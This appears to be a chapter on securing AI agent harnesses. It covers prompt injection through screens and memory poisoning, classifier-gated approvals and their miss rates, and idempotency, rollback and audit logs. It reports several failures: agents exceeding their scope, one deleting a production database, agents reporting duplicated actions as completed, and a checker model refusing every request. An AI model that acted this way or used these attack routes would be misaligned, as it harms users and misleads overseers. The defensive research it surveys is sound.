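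Agents that operate a screen need much larger plans, because the plans have to allow for pop-ups and missing buttons. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. About half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that didn't run, and mistakes in steps that rarely run can go unnoticed for a long time.

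An attacker can also steer the agent into a branch already in its plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. Every action was in the plan, but the model that read the screen had misidentified the button.

### Two quick checks

A reviewer can apply two simpler tests before choosing any of these designs. The first is whether the agent combines sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication, known as the lethal trifecta. The second is Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, which allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should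 have supervision, such as a person's approval.

Nadia's agent fails both tests. One remedy is to split the work into separate sessions. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a programming problem that requires a web search. One session examines the code and writes a research plan, another searches the web without access to the code, and a third uses the results to write the fix. A person reads each document before the next session uses it. This review is essential because the search results bring strangers' text into a session with access to the code.

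An agent can pass both tests and still do damage by mistake. Suppose Nadia limits her agent to her own records, with no access to email, so it reads nothing untrusted. She asks it to delete the door codes of tenants who have left. Two tenants are called Marek Novak, and the agent deletes the code of the one who still lives there. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database also acted without instructions from a stranger.

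An agent can also satisfy the Rule of Two and still be open to attack. Suppose Nadia's agent reads tenants' emails and manages the plumber's appointments but has no access to private data. If the reviewer doesn't count the appointment calendar as a sensitive system, the agent has only two of the properties, yet an email with injected instructions could still make it cancel every appointment. Both tests are useful for rejecting a design quickly, but passing them isn't enough to approve one.

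### Memory as delayed input

The Rule of Two applies to one session, but memory carries text from one session to the next. Nadia's agent needs memory because a repair can take weeks, and it has to remember that the plumber has ordered a part. Suppose a stranger writes that the plumber has a new email address, and the agent saves this as a note. Three weeks later, Nadia asks the agent to send the plumber a door code. It sends the code to the stranger, even though the new session contains no outside email, only a note in the agent's own words.

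*PerMIT* (2026) describes an attack in which one untrusted tool call plants an instruction that takes effect only in a later session. A defence that examines one turn at a time can miss it. *PerMIT* also notes that shared memory can contaminate other users' sessions even when there is no attacker. For example, if another manager who shares Nadia's agent tells it that a building's repairs need no approval, the agent might apply that to Nadia's repairs too.

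A few planted notes may be enough to compromise an agent's memory. *SMSR* (2026) cites an experiment in which 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 led to 48% poisoned retrieval. Those entries made up only 9% of the store, so the agent retrieved them far more often than chance would predict. *SMSR* also reports that legitimate memories dilute an attack, which suggests that a new agent with an almost empty memory is especially exposed.

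An agent that freely saves and retrieves notes performs better on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). Existing prompt injection defences only partly covered attacks made through saved notes. Checking notes as the agent saves them isn't enough either. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks became much less effective when an attack went beyond direct corruption, for example by combining several entries or staying dormant until a particular context arose. One note might say that urgent repairs go to the emergency contractor, and another might give a false address for that contractor. Each note looks harmless, but together they redirect the work.

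**Provenance.** The harness should therefore record where each note came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that this information is easy to lose, because when an agent summarises a web page, the summary looks like the agent's own note. The paper proposes that software outside the model record the true origin, and that rewriting a note never increase what it can authorise. In Nadia's case, the plumber's new address would stay untrusted however often the agent rephrased it.

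*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted candidate notes separate from trusted memory, which accepts only structured entries with little authority. Software outside the model controls what moves from the notes into trusted memory. The paper acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive. Nadia's agent could easily store an appointment date, but perhaps not the plumber's long explanation of why the pipe keeps leaking.

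Checking a note's provenance doesn't catch an honest mistake about trusted information. If Nadia says the plumber is away this week and the agent saves "the plumber has left", the note has a trusted source but is wrong. Before any action that is hard to undo, the agent should look up the current fact in the original records and use the note only as a reminder.

**Expiry.** An expiry date works only if the harness counts from the date of the original source. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes persistence, where the original entry remains, from propagation, where the agent copies its content into new entries or rewrites harmless ones to include it. If notes expire 30 days after their last rewrite and the agent rewrites its summary of the plumber's details every week, the false address never expires. A short limit can also remove notes the agent still needs.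 If the part takes 35 days to arrive, the agent will no longer have a record of why Nadia ordered it. It makes sense to set different limits for different kinds of notes, and to keep open jobs in an ordinary database.

**Deletion.** Propagation also makes deletion harder, because removing the first note leaves any copies in place. To find them, the harness has to record which notes were in the model's context when it wrote each new one. Tracing copies this way will flag too many notes, since the model may have read twenty and used one. Nadia could delete every flagged note and lose some useful history, or check each one against her records. She would also have to change any door code the agent had already sent.

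## Approval by people and by classifiers

A policy gate can hold a tool call until a person approves it, or a classifier does, as in Claude Code's auto mode. This helps when nobody could have written the right rule in advance. Suppose Lena asks her coding agent to delete the old test results for tickets 40 to 60. Some of them belong to a colleague, and Lena knows whether she meant to include those.

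### What an approver needs

An approver first has to be able to tell what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command that normally clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command deletes only the old build in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

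Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs a proposed command in an isolated container, then gives the approver a short report of the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it tried to make. They tested Caper on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the code behind the command was harmful. When a model acting as approver saw only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the harmful ones still did damage. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. A hostile program could still detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until later.

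The approver also needs context, such as who owns the test results, and few enough requests to read each one. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that didn't show what a command would do contributed to 31 of the reported incidents.

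Finally, the approver has to be able to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. A harness therefore shouldn't treat them as a sign that the user wants future approvals of the same action to be automatic.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how well people review permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

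The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the same testers had also reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, the number of blocked commands would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for the testers too.

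People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command.

A staged test can't show exactly how people behave at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and developers might look harder at a command that would wipe their own database. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%.

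Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. They may be inattentive, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The 62% of users who had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands are better evidence that users found the prompts a burden.

People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those. The actions were far milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so the rates aren't directly comparable.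 The prompts were also few and in plain language.

### Auto mode's two stages

Auto mode's classifier decides in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons before deciding. Anthropic removes tool results from this text, and also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

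A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

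The second stage prevents most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. On a task with 500 harmless calls, a false alarm rate of 0.4% gives two false alarms on average, and an 87% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. The first stage alone would give about 42 and reach the limit of twenty before the task was half done.

The risk from misses grows with the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts. With a miss rate of 17%, and again assuming independence, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is $1-0.83^k$, which is 17% for one attempt and 53% for four.

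These figures are rough, because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for nine out of 52 is about 9% to 30%, so the chance that at least one of four attempts gets through could be anywhere from 31% to 76%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also tuned the first stage on the same set, which may make the results better than they would be on new cases.

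In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission when the agent tried to overwrite the code's recorded history. Anthropic hadn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall.

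### Limits the user never stated

Independent tests found much higher miss rates when the user's request was vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope, such as a request to clean up files that didn't say whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. It doesn't check edits to files inside the project, so 36.8% of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the request.

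In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They recorded each agent's actions, added a sentence to the request stating its limits, such as "only results owned by Lena", and had the agent's checker judge the actions again.

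| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a careful stranger reading the same text could easily have made the same mistake. Lena can judge such actions better because she knows what she meant, but the harness loses that advantage if it sends the approval request to a colleague who wasn't there when she gave the task.

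Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Replacing Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 of 24 actions to 1, but the new model had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. The Claude Code figures are also noisy, since the original checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

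Stating the limits also changed the agents' behaviour. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action. These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas real users will leave things out. None of these tests included an attacker.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

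Anthropic's August article also compares real sessions from May and June 2026. At the level of damage to production systems, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

These are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each flagged session for how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline caught all six. If it flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged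 sessions in each mode, so a reader can't rule out this explanation.

Users also chose their mode. Anthropic's March launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a feature that people had to turn on, and it became the default only in August. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more production damage because they contain more production work. Session length may bias the comparison the other way, since auto mode lets an agent work longer without interruption and so gives it more chances to do harm.

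The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but changing the severity threshold fixes neither problem. Randomly assigning similar tasks to the two modes would give a better answer. Until somebody does that, the 1,053-tester study is better evidence than the comparison of real sessions, because both approvers in the tester study judged the same commands.

### Misleading the classifier

A classifier doesn't tire, but an attacker can try to mislead it, and it may share the agent's blind spots if the two models are similar. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test gives better evidence of the value of automatic review in Codex, where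 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on.

In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests, which then sends out all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can cause harm. Caper's trial run might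 expose the helper, but restricting access works even if the helper does nothing harmful during the trial.

### Choosing what to ask about

Asking a person to approve fewer actions can stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions over many long sessions. If the harness asks about every action and a tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops five. If it asks only about the riskiest tenth of actions, which includes 80 of the dangerous ones, and a fresher reviewer catches 17% of those, the reviewer stops about 14. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, but it doesn't test real people. The gain depends on correctly identifying the riskiest actions, and another safeguard has to handle the 20 dangerous actions that the reviewer never sees.

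*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests confirming the goal and scope before work starts, then letting low-risk actions run, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. For Lena's agent, that could look like this:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Edit code in a separate copy of the project | Run it and review the changes later |
| Delete test results | Confirm the owner and ticket range once, at the start |
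| Run an unfamiliar script in staging | Use a classifier that sees the script's effects |
| Email a customer | Show Lena the recipient and the full text |
| Delete a production volume | Refuse under a fixed rule |

Asking the user to approve only irreversible actions is a good starting point, but the harness has to recognise them. Even fetching a web page can irreversibly leak a secret. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve leaking data, so a user who wants to send the data anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

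Users may not set these limits well on their own. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer overreaching actions than the people who were asked about every action. The developer should therefore provide sensible defaults.

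Approving a plan gives people one decision instead of dozens, and they seem to take it more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may be about software design rather than danger. Approving a plan also doesn't mean a person has thought about it independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with an agent that leaned towards one of two defensible choices, picked at random. Across four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time.

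For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. In its own study, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that an ordinary permission prompt isn't enough for this. A production change needs a separate review that shows its effects, preferably done by a second engineer who hasn't spent hours approving the agent's requests.

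## Retries, transactions and rollback

Even after an action is approved, the harness may be unable to determine whether it ran. In the earlier example, the office assistant paid the print shop's €240 invoice twice because the bank's confirmation got lost. The agent gets the same timeout whether the confirmation was lost, the request never reached the bank, or the request is in a queue and the bank will pay in a few minutes.

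| What happened | Retry at once | Assume success | Check, and retry if no payment shows | Retry with the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request never arrived | Paid once | Never paid | Paid once | Paid once |
| Bank paid, confirmation lost | Paid twice | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
| Request still in the queue | Paid twice | Paid once | Paid twice if the check comes too early | Paid once |

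Checking whether a payment went through before sending it again prevents errors unless the first payment is still in transit. The policy in the last column gives the right result in every row, but only if the bank supports it.

### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

*Idempotency* is the property that repeating a request has no further effect after the first time. Setting a meeting to 3 p.m. has this property already, but making a payment doesn't. An *idempotency key* adds it:

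1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for this payment and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The bank pays and stores the key with the result.
4. If a request with the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result and doesn't pay.

The key has to identify one intended action. If the harness computed it from the payee and the amount alone, next month's €240 invoice would be treated as a repeat and the print shop would not be paid. If the model generated a new key for each attempt, every retry would be treated as a new payment.

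Providers also limit how long a key works. According to Stripe's documentation page *Idempotent requests*, the payment company may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a request that reuses the key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a limit of only 30 minutes for its billing service. An agent whose payment request times out on Friday and who waits until Monday for a person's advice could therefore pay twice, even if it retries with the same key.

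The harness can crash too, so it needs its own record. An *action ledger* is a durable list of the side effects the agent has requested and the state of each. The harness writes an entry before it sends a payment, marks the entry as in flight, and closes it when the confirmation arrives. After a crash, the open entries are the ones to investigate. Without the early entry, the restarted harness would have no record of the payment.

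*Reconciliation* compares the open entries with the target's records. If the bank shows the payment, the harness closes the entry. If the bank can rule the payment out, the harness retries with the same key. If the bank can't tell, the entry stays open and a person takes over.

If a duplicate still happens, it can only be corrected with a *compensating action*, such as asking the print shop for a refund. A refund restores the balance but doesn't reverse other effects of the duplicate, such as a bill that may have bounced in the meantime. A compensating action is also a tool call that can time out, so it needs its own key and ledger entry. If the agent is allowed to issue refunds itself, an attacker who steers it gains another way to move money. The policy gate can limit this risk by allowing refunds only against duplicates already in the ledger.

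### Preventing repeats is not the same as recovering

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) built a runtime with all of these parts, then removed some of them to see what each contributed. The November 2026 study used 96 responses that models had given in 24 constructed cases. Xu replayed the same responses in every configuration, so differences in the results came from the runtime, not the model. Each action added an alert, updated a ticket, or moved a case from one state to another.

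Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes at chosen moments, lost responses and failed disk writes. A database separate from the runtime's ledger recorded what had really happened at the target. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, and these counts were the same on both:

| Outcome | Full design | Reduced design |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects after a crash or a repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200, in each of three simpler designs |
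| Effects with no final ledger entry | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170, without the ledger |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300, without the ledger |
| Outcomes left ambiguous after a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100, without reconciliation |

The paper's title comes from the last row, the design without reconciliation. That design still had a ledger and keys, and it never repeated an action. But whenever it crashed after an action had taken effect, it couldn't establish whether the action had happened. For the office assistant, the bank would have paid the print shop exactly once, while the company's books still showed the payment as open. Somebody in accounts might then pay the invoice again by hand.

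In a follow-up with lost and delayed responses, the simpler designs repeated all the alerts and ticket updates but none of the case transitions, for a total of 66 in 100. The target accepted a transition only if the case was still in the expected starting state, so the second request failed. Where a service offers such a condition ("pay invoice 118 if it is unpaid"), using it protects against repeated actions with little effort.

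Part of the contrast follows from the definitions, because a design with no ledger can't have a final ledger entry. Xu built both the runtime and the target, and the thousands of trials reuse 24 cases. The results are good evidence of what each mechanism does, but they don't show how often agents pay twice in ordinary use.

The full design ran at 42 operations a second on Linux, about one-seventh of the simplest design's 319. Refusing actions that lacked valid authority stopped all 100 unauthorised attempts with no measurable loss of speed. The full design did not close an action without stored evidence. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, although some had already taken effect. An attacker who can fill the disk that holds the evidence could therefore leave most of a company's payments unresolved.

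### Model, harness or tool contract

A developer could try to use the model, the harness or the *tool contract* to prevent duplicates. The tool contract is the set of rules a service sets for its calls, such as whether it accepts a key. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026) compared the three in 25,930 runs, using six simulated services, nine models and three production harnesses.

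The rate of duplicate writes depended on the fault. When a write had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in flight, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, the rate was 74%. That last fault produces no error message, so the agent has no reason to check.

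In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. It then opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported the task as completed. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the original request, which made the second a duplicate. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate, so a user who reads only the final report will usually miss the duplicate.

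Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a request times out at time $t_0$ and never ran. An agent that always finishes such a task within a further time $T$ must send the request again by $t_0 + T$. Now suppose that the original was only slow and takes effect at $t_0 + \delta$, where

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

and $\lambda$ is the lag before a new effect shows up in a search. Every check the agent makes before resending gives the same answer as if the request had never run. The agent therefore resends, and the action happens twice.

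Waiting longer before checking works well only if the service has a known maximum delay. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs, compared with 43% for one that waited 60 seconds. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the figure only to 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness automatically attached an idempotency key to every write, the figure was 94% and the average run took a minute and a half.

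The contract made the largest difference for these harder faults. When Li let every write accept a key and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault. They retried a slow request with its original key 432 times, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. A harness can prevent both errors by assigning the key itself and overriding any key the model supplies.

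Otherwise the choice of harness hardly mattered, with one exception. Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically, without telling the program that uses them. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%, because a lost confirmation became a duplicate before the model had a chance to check. (Such retries can also overload a struggling service.)

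Two other results are evidence against safeguards that protect less than they appear to. The strongest models repeated about 30% of writes that they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of writes that they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. A lookup that misses slow requests was therefore worse than none, although Li's simulated operator always knew the truth and a real one might not. Li also tested a layer in the harness, with a message telling the model that the layer would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked for help less often, and its duplicates from slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

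Li recommends that every tool accept a key for writes that aren't naturally idempotent, offer a way to look up each write, and document its longest delays. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, propose a similar declaration for each tool, listing the fields that make up its key and whether it reads, writes or makes a change that can't be undone. A reviewer can ask for the same information about each tool and treat a payment tool without keys as unsuitable for automatic retries.

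### Prepare, validate, commit

A key protects one call, but a task usually has many, and a failure halfway through can leave some done and others not. Databases handle this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to an agent's whole task and call the result a semantic transaction.

In their example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs that happen to contain an API key (a password that one program uses with another), summarises them, writes a repair note and drafts a message to the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable by itself. Cordon handles the task in three phases:

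1. **Prepare.** The repair note goes into a shadow copy of the workspace, which the agent can read but nobody else sees. The Slack message goes into an outbox. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks all the pending changes together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the policy. Here it finds a path from a secret to an outside channel.
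3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon moves the files into the real workspace and releases the outbox. In this case it discards the note and the message.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. An ordinary agent let all 45 effects through, adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers had built the workflows around risks that span several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch, so the gap would probably be smaller on a more ordinary mix of attacks.

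The rollback results are also useful for reliability alone. After a failed step, Cordon undid the file changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Resetting the files with Git left a median of 73 unwanted differences, and the agent could not continue correctly in any trial. Adding Git's clean-up command let it continue correctly in 12 of 15.

When every approval was granted, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6. When Cordon's risky transactions were rejected, tasks took 23.6 seconds on average because the agent skipped the later steps. Completion rates on two sets of harmless tasks didn't fall.

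Cordon can roll back a change to a file because nobody outside the transaction has seen it. It can't roll back an email, because once the recipient's mail server accepts the message, a copy sits on a machine the sender doesn't control. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient may already have read the original. Cordon therefore delays sending, the last step it controls. If it crashes while releasing the outbox, it resends a message only if it has evidence that the first dispatch failed.

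Delaying an agent's actions has a drawback that the benchmarks may not capture. An agent that must ask a plumber for a date before booking the visit can't hold the question until the end of the task. It has to commit in stages, and the check on the first stage can't take the later ones into account. Some tools also change things that Cordon can't observe. Cordon either blocks these or records them as outside its protection.

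### Restoring the agent without restoring the world

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state, including its text so far and its place in the task. After a crash, the harness can restore the checkpoint so the agent doesn't have to start again. Even a successful restore can do damage, because it returns the agent to an earlier state without reversing what the agent has since done in outside systems such as a bank. The more common worry is that the saved copy is gone, as PocketOS feared about its backups.

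Suppose the office assistant pays the print shop and then crashes, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent's text no longer contains the payment, so the model requests it again. A conventional program would repeat the request exactly, including its reference number, and the bank would recognise the duplicate, but a model writes the request afresh and may choose a different reference number, in which case the bank would treat it as a new payment.

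In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a duplicate in all ten of their trials with a restore and in none of ten without one. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once. An ordinary crash is enough to cause a duplicate. But a payee who also runs one of the agent's tools has a motive to cause the crash, so they also treat the problem as an attack, which they call "semantic rollback".

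Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also revive authority it has already used. Suppose a manager gives a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. If somebody then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, its state contains the approval again, apparently unused. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine may accept it again, even for a different customer. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, such a service accepted both of the reused approvals it received, while a service that kept a list of spent approvals rejected every one. Two attempts is a very small sample, but the result follows from how the services work.

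The main defence is to keep records that must never be rolled back, including the action ledger, the idempotency keys and the list of used approvals, outside the state that a restore replaces. If the ledger were part of the checkpoint, restoring it would erase the entry for a payment made after the checkpoint. Each approval should also specify the exact action, so that permission to delete one customer's data can't be used to delete another's.

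ACRFence is a proposed proxy between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, it compares each new call with the log. If the agent repeats an earlier request, the proxy returns the recorded result without running the call. If the request differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, the proxy blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

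A language model would judge whether each difference is harmless, like a new timestamp, or matters, like a new payee. Zheng and colleagues had tested the attacks but not yet built this defence, and they acknowledge that the judging model could make mistakes or be manipulated. For a payment tool, a developer could avoid using a model by comparing a fixed set of fields, such as the payee, amount and invoice number.

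Rolling back the harness's own software raises the same conflict. Suppose version 12 closes a hole in the payment check but crashes on long invoices. Going back to version 11 restores service but reopens the hole. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues reject allowing every rollback as insecure and allowing none as unreliable.

They recommend a minimum acceptable security version, a number stored outside the software that can only increase. A version below the minimum won't install. Suppose version 12 fixes a security flaw in version 11. Version 12 leaves the minimum unchanged, because the fix can have bugs and the team may need to roll back. Once version 12 has proved stable, version 13 raises the minimum so that nobody can reinstall version 11, by mistake or on purpose. A team could apply the same rule to an agent's permission policies and plug-ins.

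### The record as evidence and as a target

The ledger that a harness uses for recovery also helps an investigator work out what happened. Recovery needs the key, target and state of each action, but an investigation needs more. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance calls for, including the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data the agent accessed and the result of the policy check. The harness should record these at the time of the event, because a later reconstruction may omit some. It should also record the arguments of each call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a current draft standard doesn't require them, although an auditor can't tell whether an approval covered an email without knowing the recipient.

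**Tamper resistance.** A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data does. In a *hash chain*, the fingerprint of each entry $e_i$ also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches and the chain breaks there. In one test, Xu's full design detected all 89 alterations, and a version without this protection detected none. But an intruder with full control of the log can alter an entry and then recompute every later fingerprint. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, notes that this is detectable only if a copy of the latest fingerprint exists elsewhere. That copy can be public, as in the design described in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which publishes fingerprints but keeps the sensitive records private.

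A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026), in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agent harnesses' own logs. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of them, but comparison with a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The outside log recorded every request to the model and every reply, so anything that appeared only there was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log was a fabrication or a rewrite.

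For payments, the bank statement can serve as the outside log, so comparing it with the ledger can help with both recovery and security. A payment on the statement with no ledger entry might come from a crash before the entry was written or from a compromised plug-in. The comparison reveals the gap but not its cause. In Zhao's constructed example, a correctly signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

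**Secrets and redaction.** A full record of tool calls is worth stealing because it contains account numbers, door codes and access tokens. Someone who wants to hide an action also has a reason to attack it. The agent itself may leak the record, as in Cordon's example, which starts with an API key in a log. The safest approach is to keep secrets out of the record. When the policy gate holds the credentials, as in Kodathala's design, a tool call only needs to refer to them by name. Stripe similarly advises against putting email addresses in idempotency keys.

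Harvard's *Best Practices* on logging recommends encrypting logs and allowing systems only to add entries and administrators only to read them. Read access also needs limits, because people can abuse even read-only access for debugging, as O'Reilly's page for the chapter *Investigating Systems*, from Google's book on secure and reliable systems, warns.

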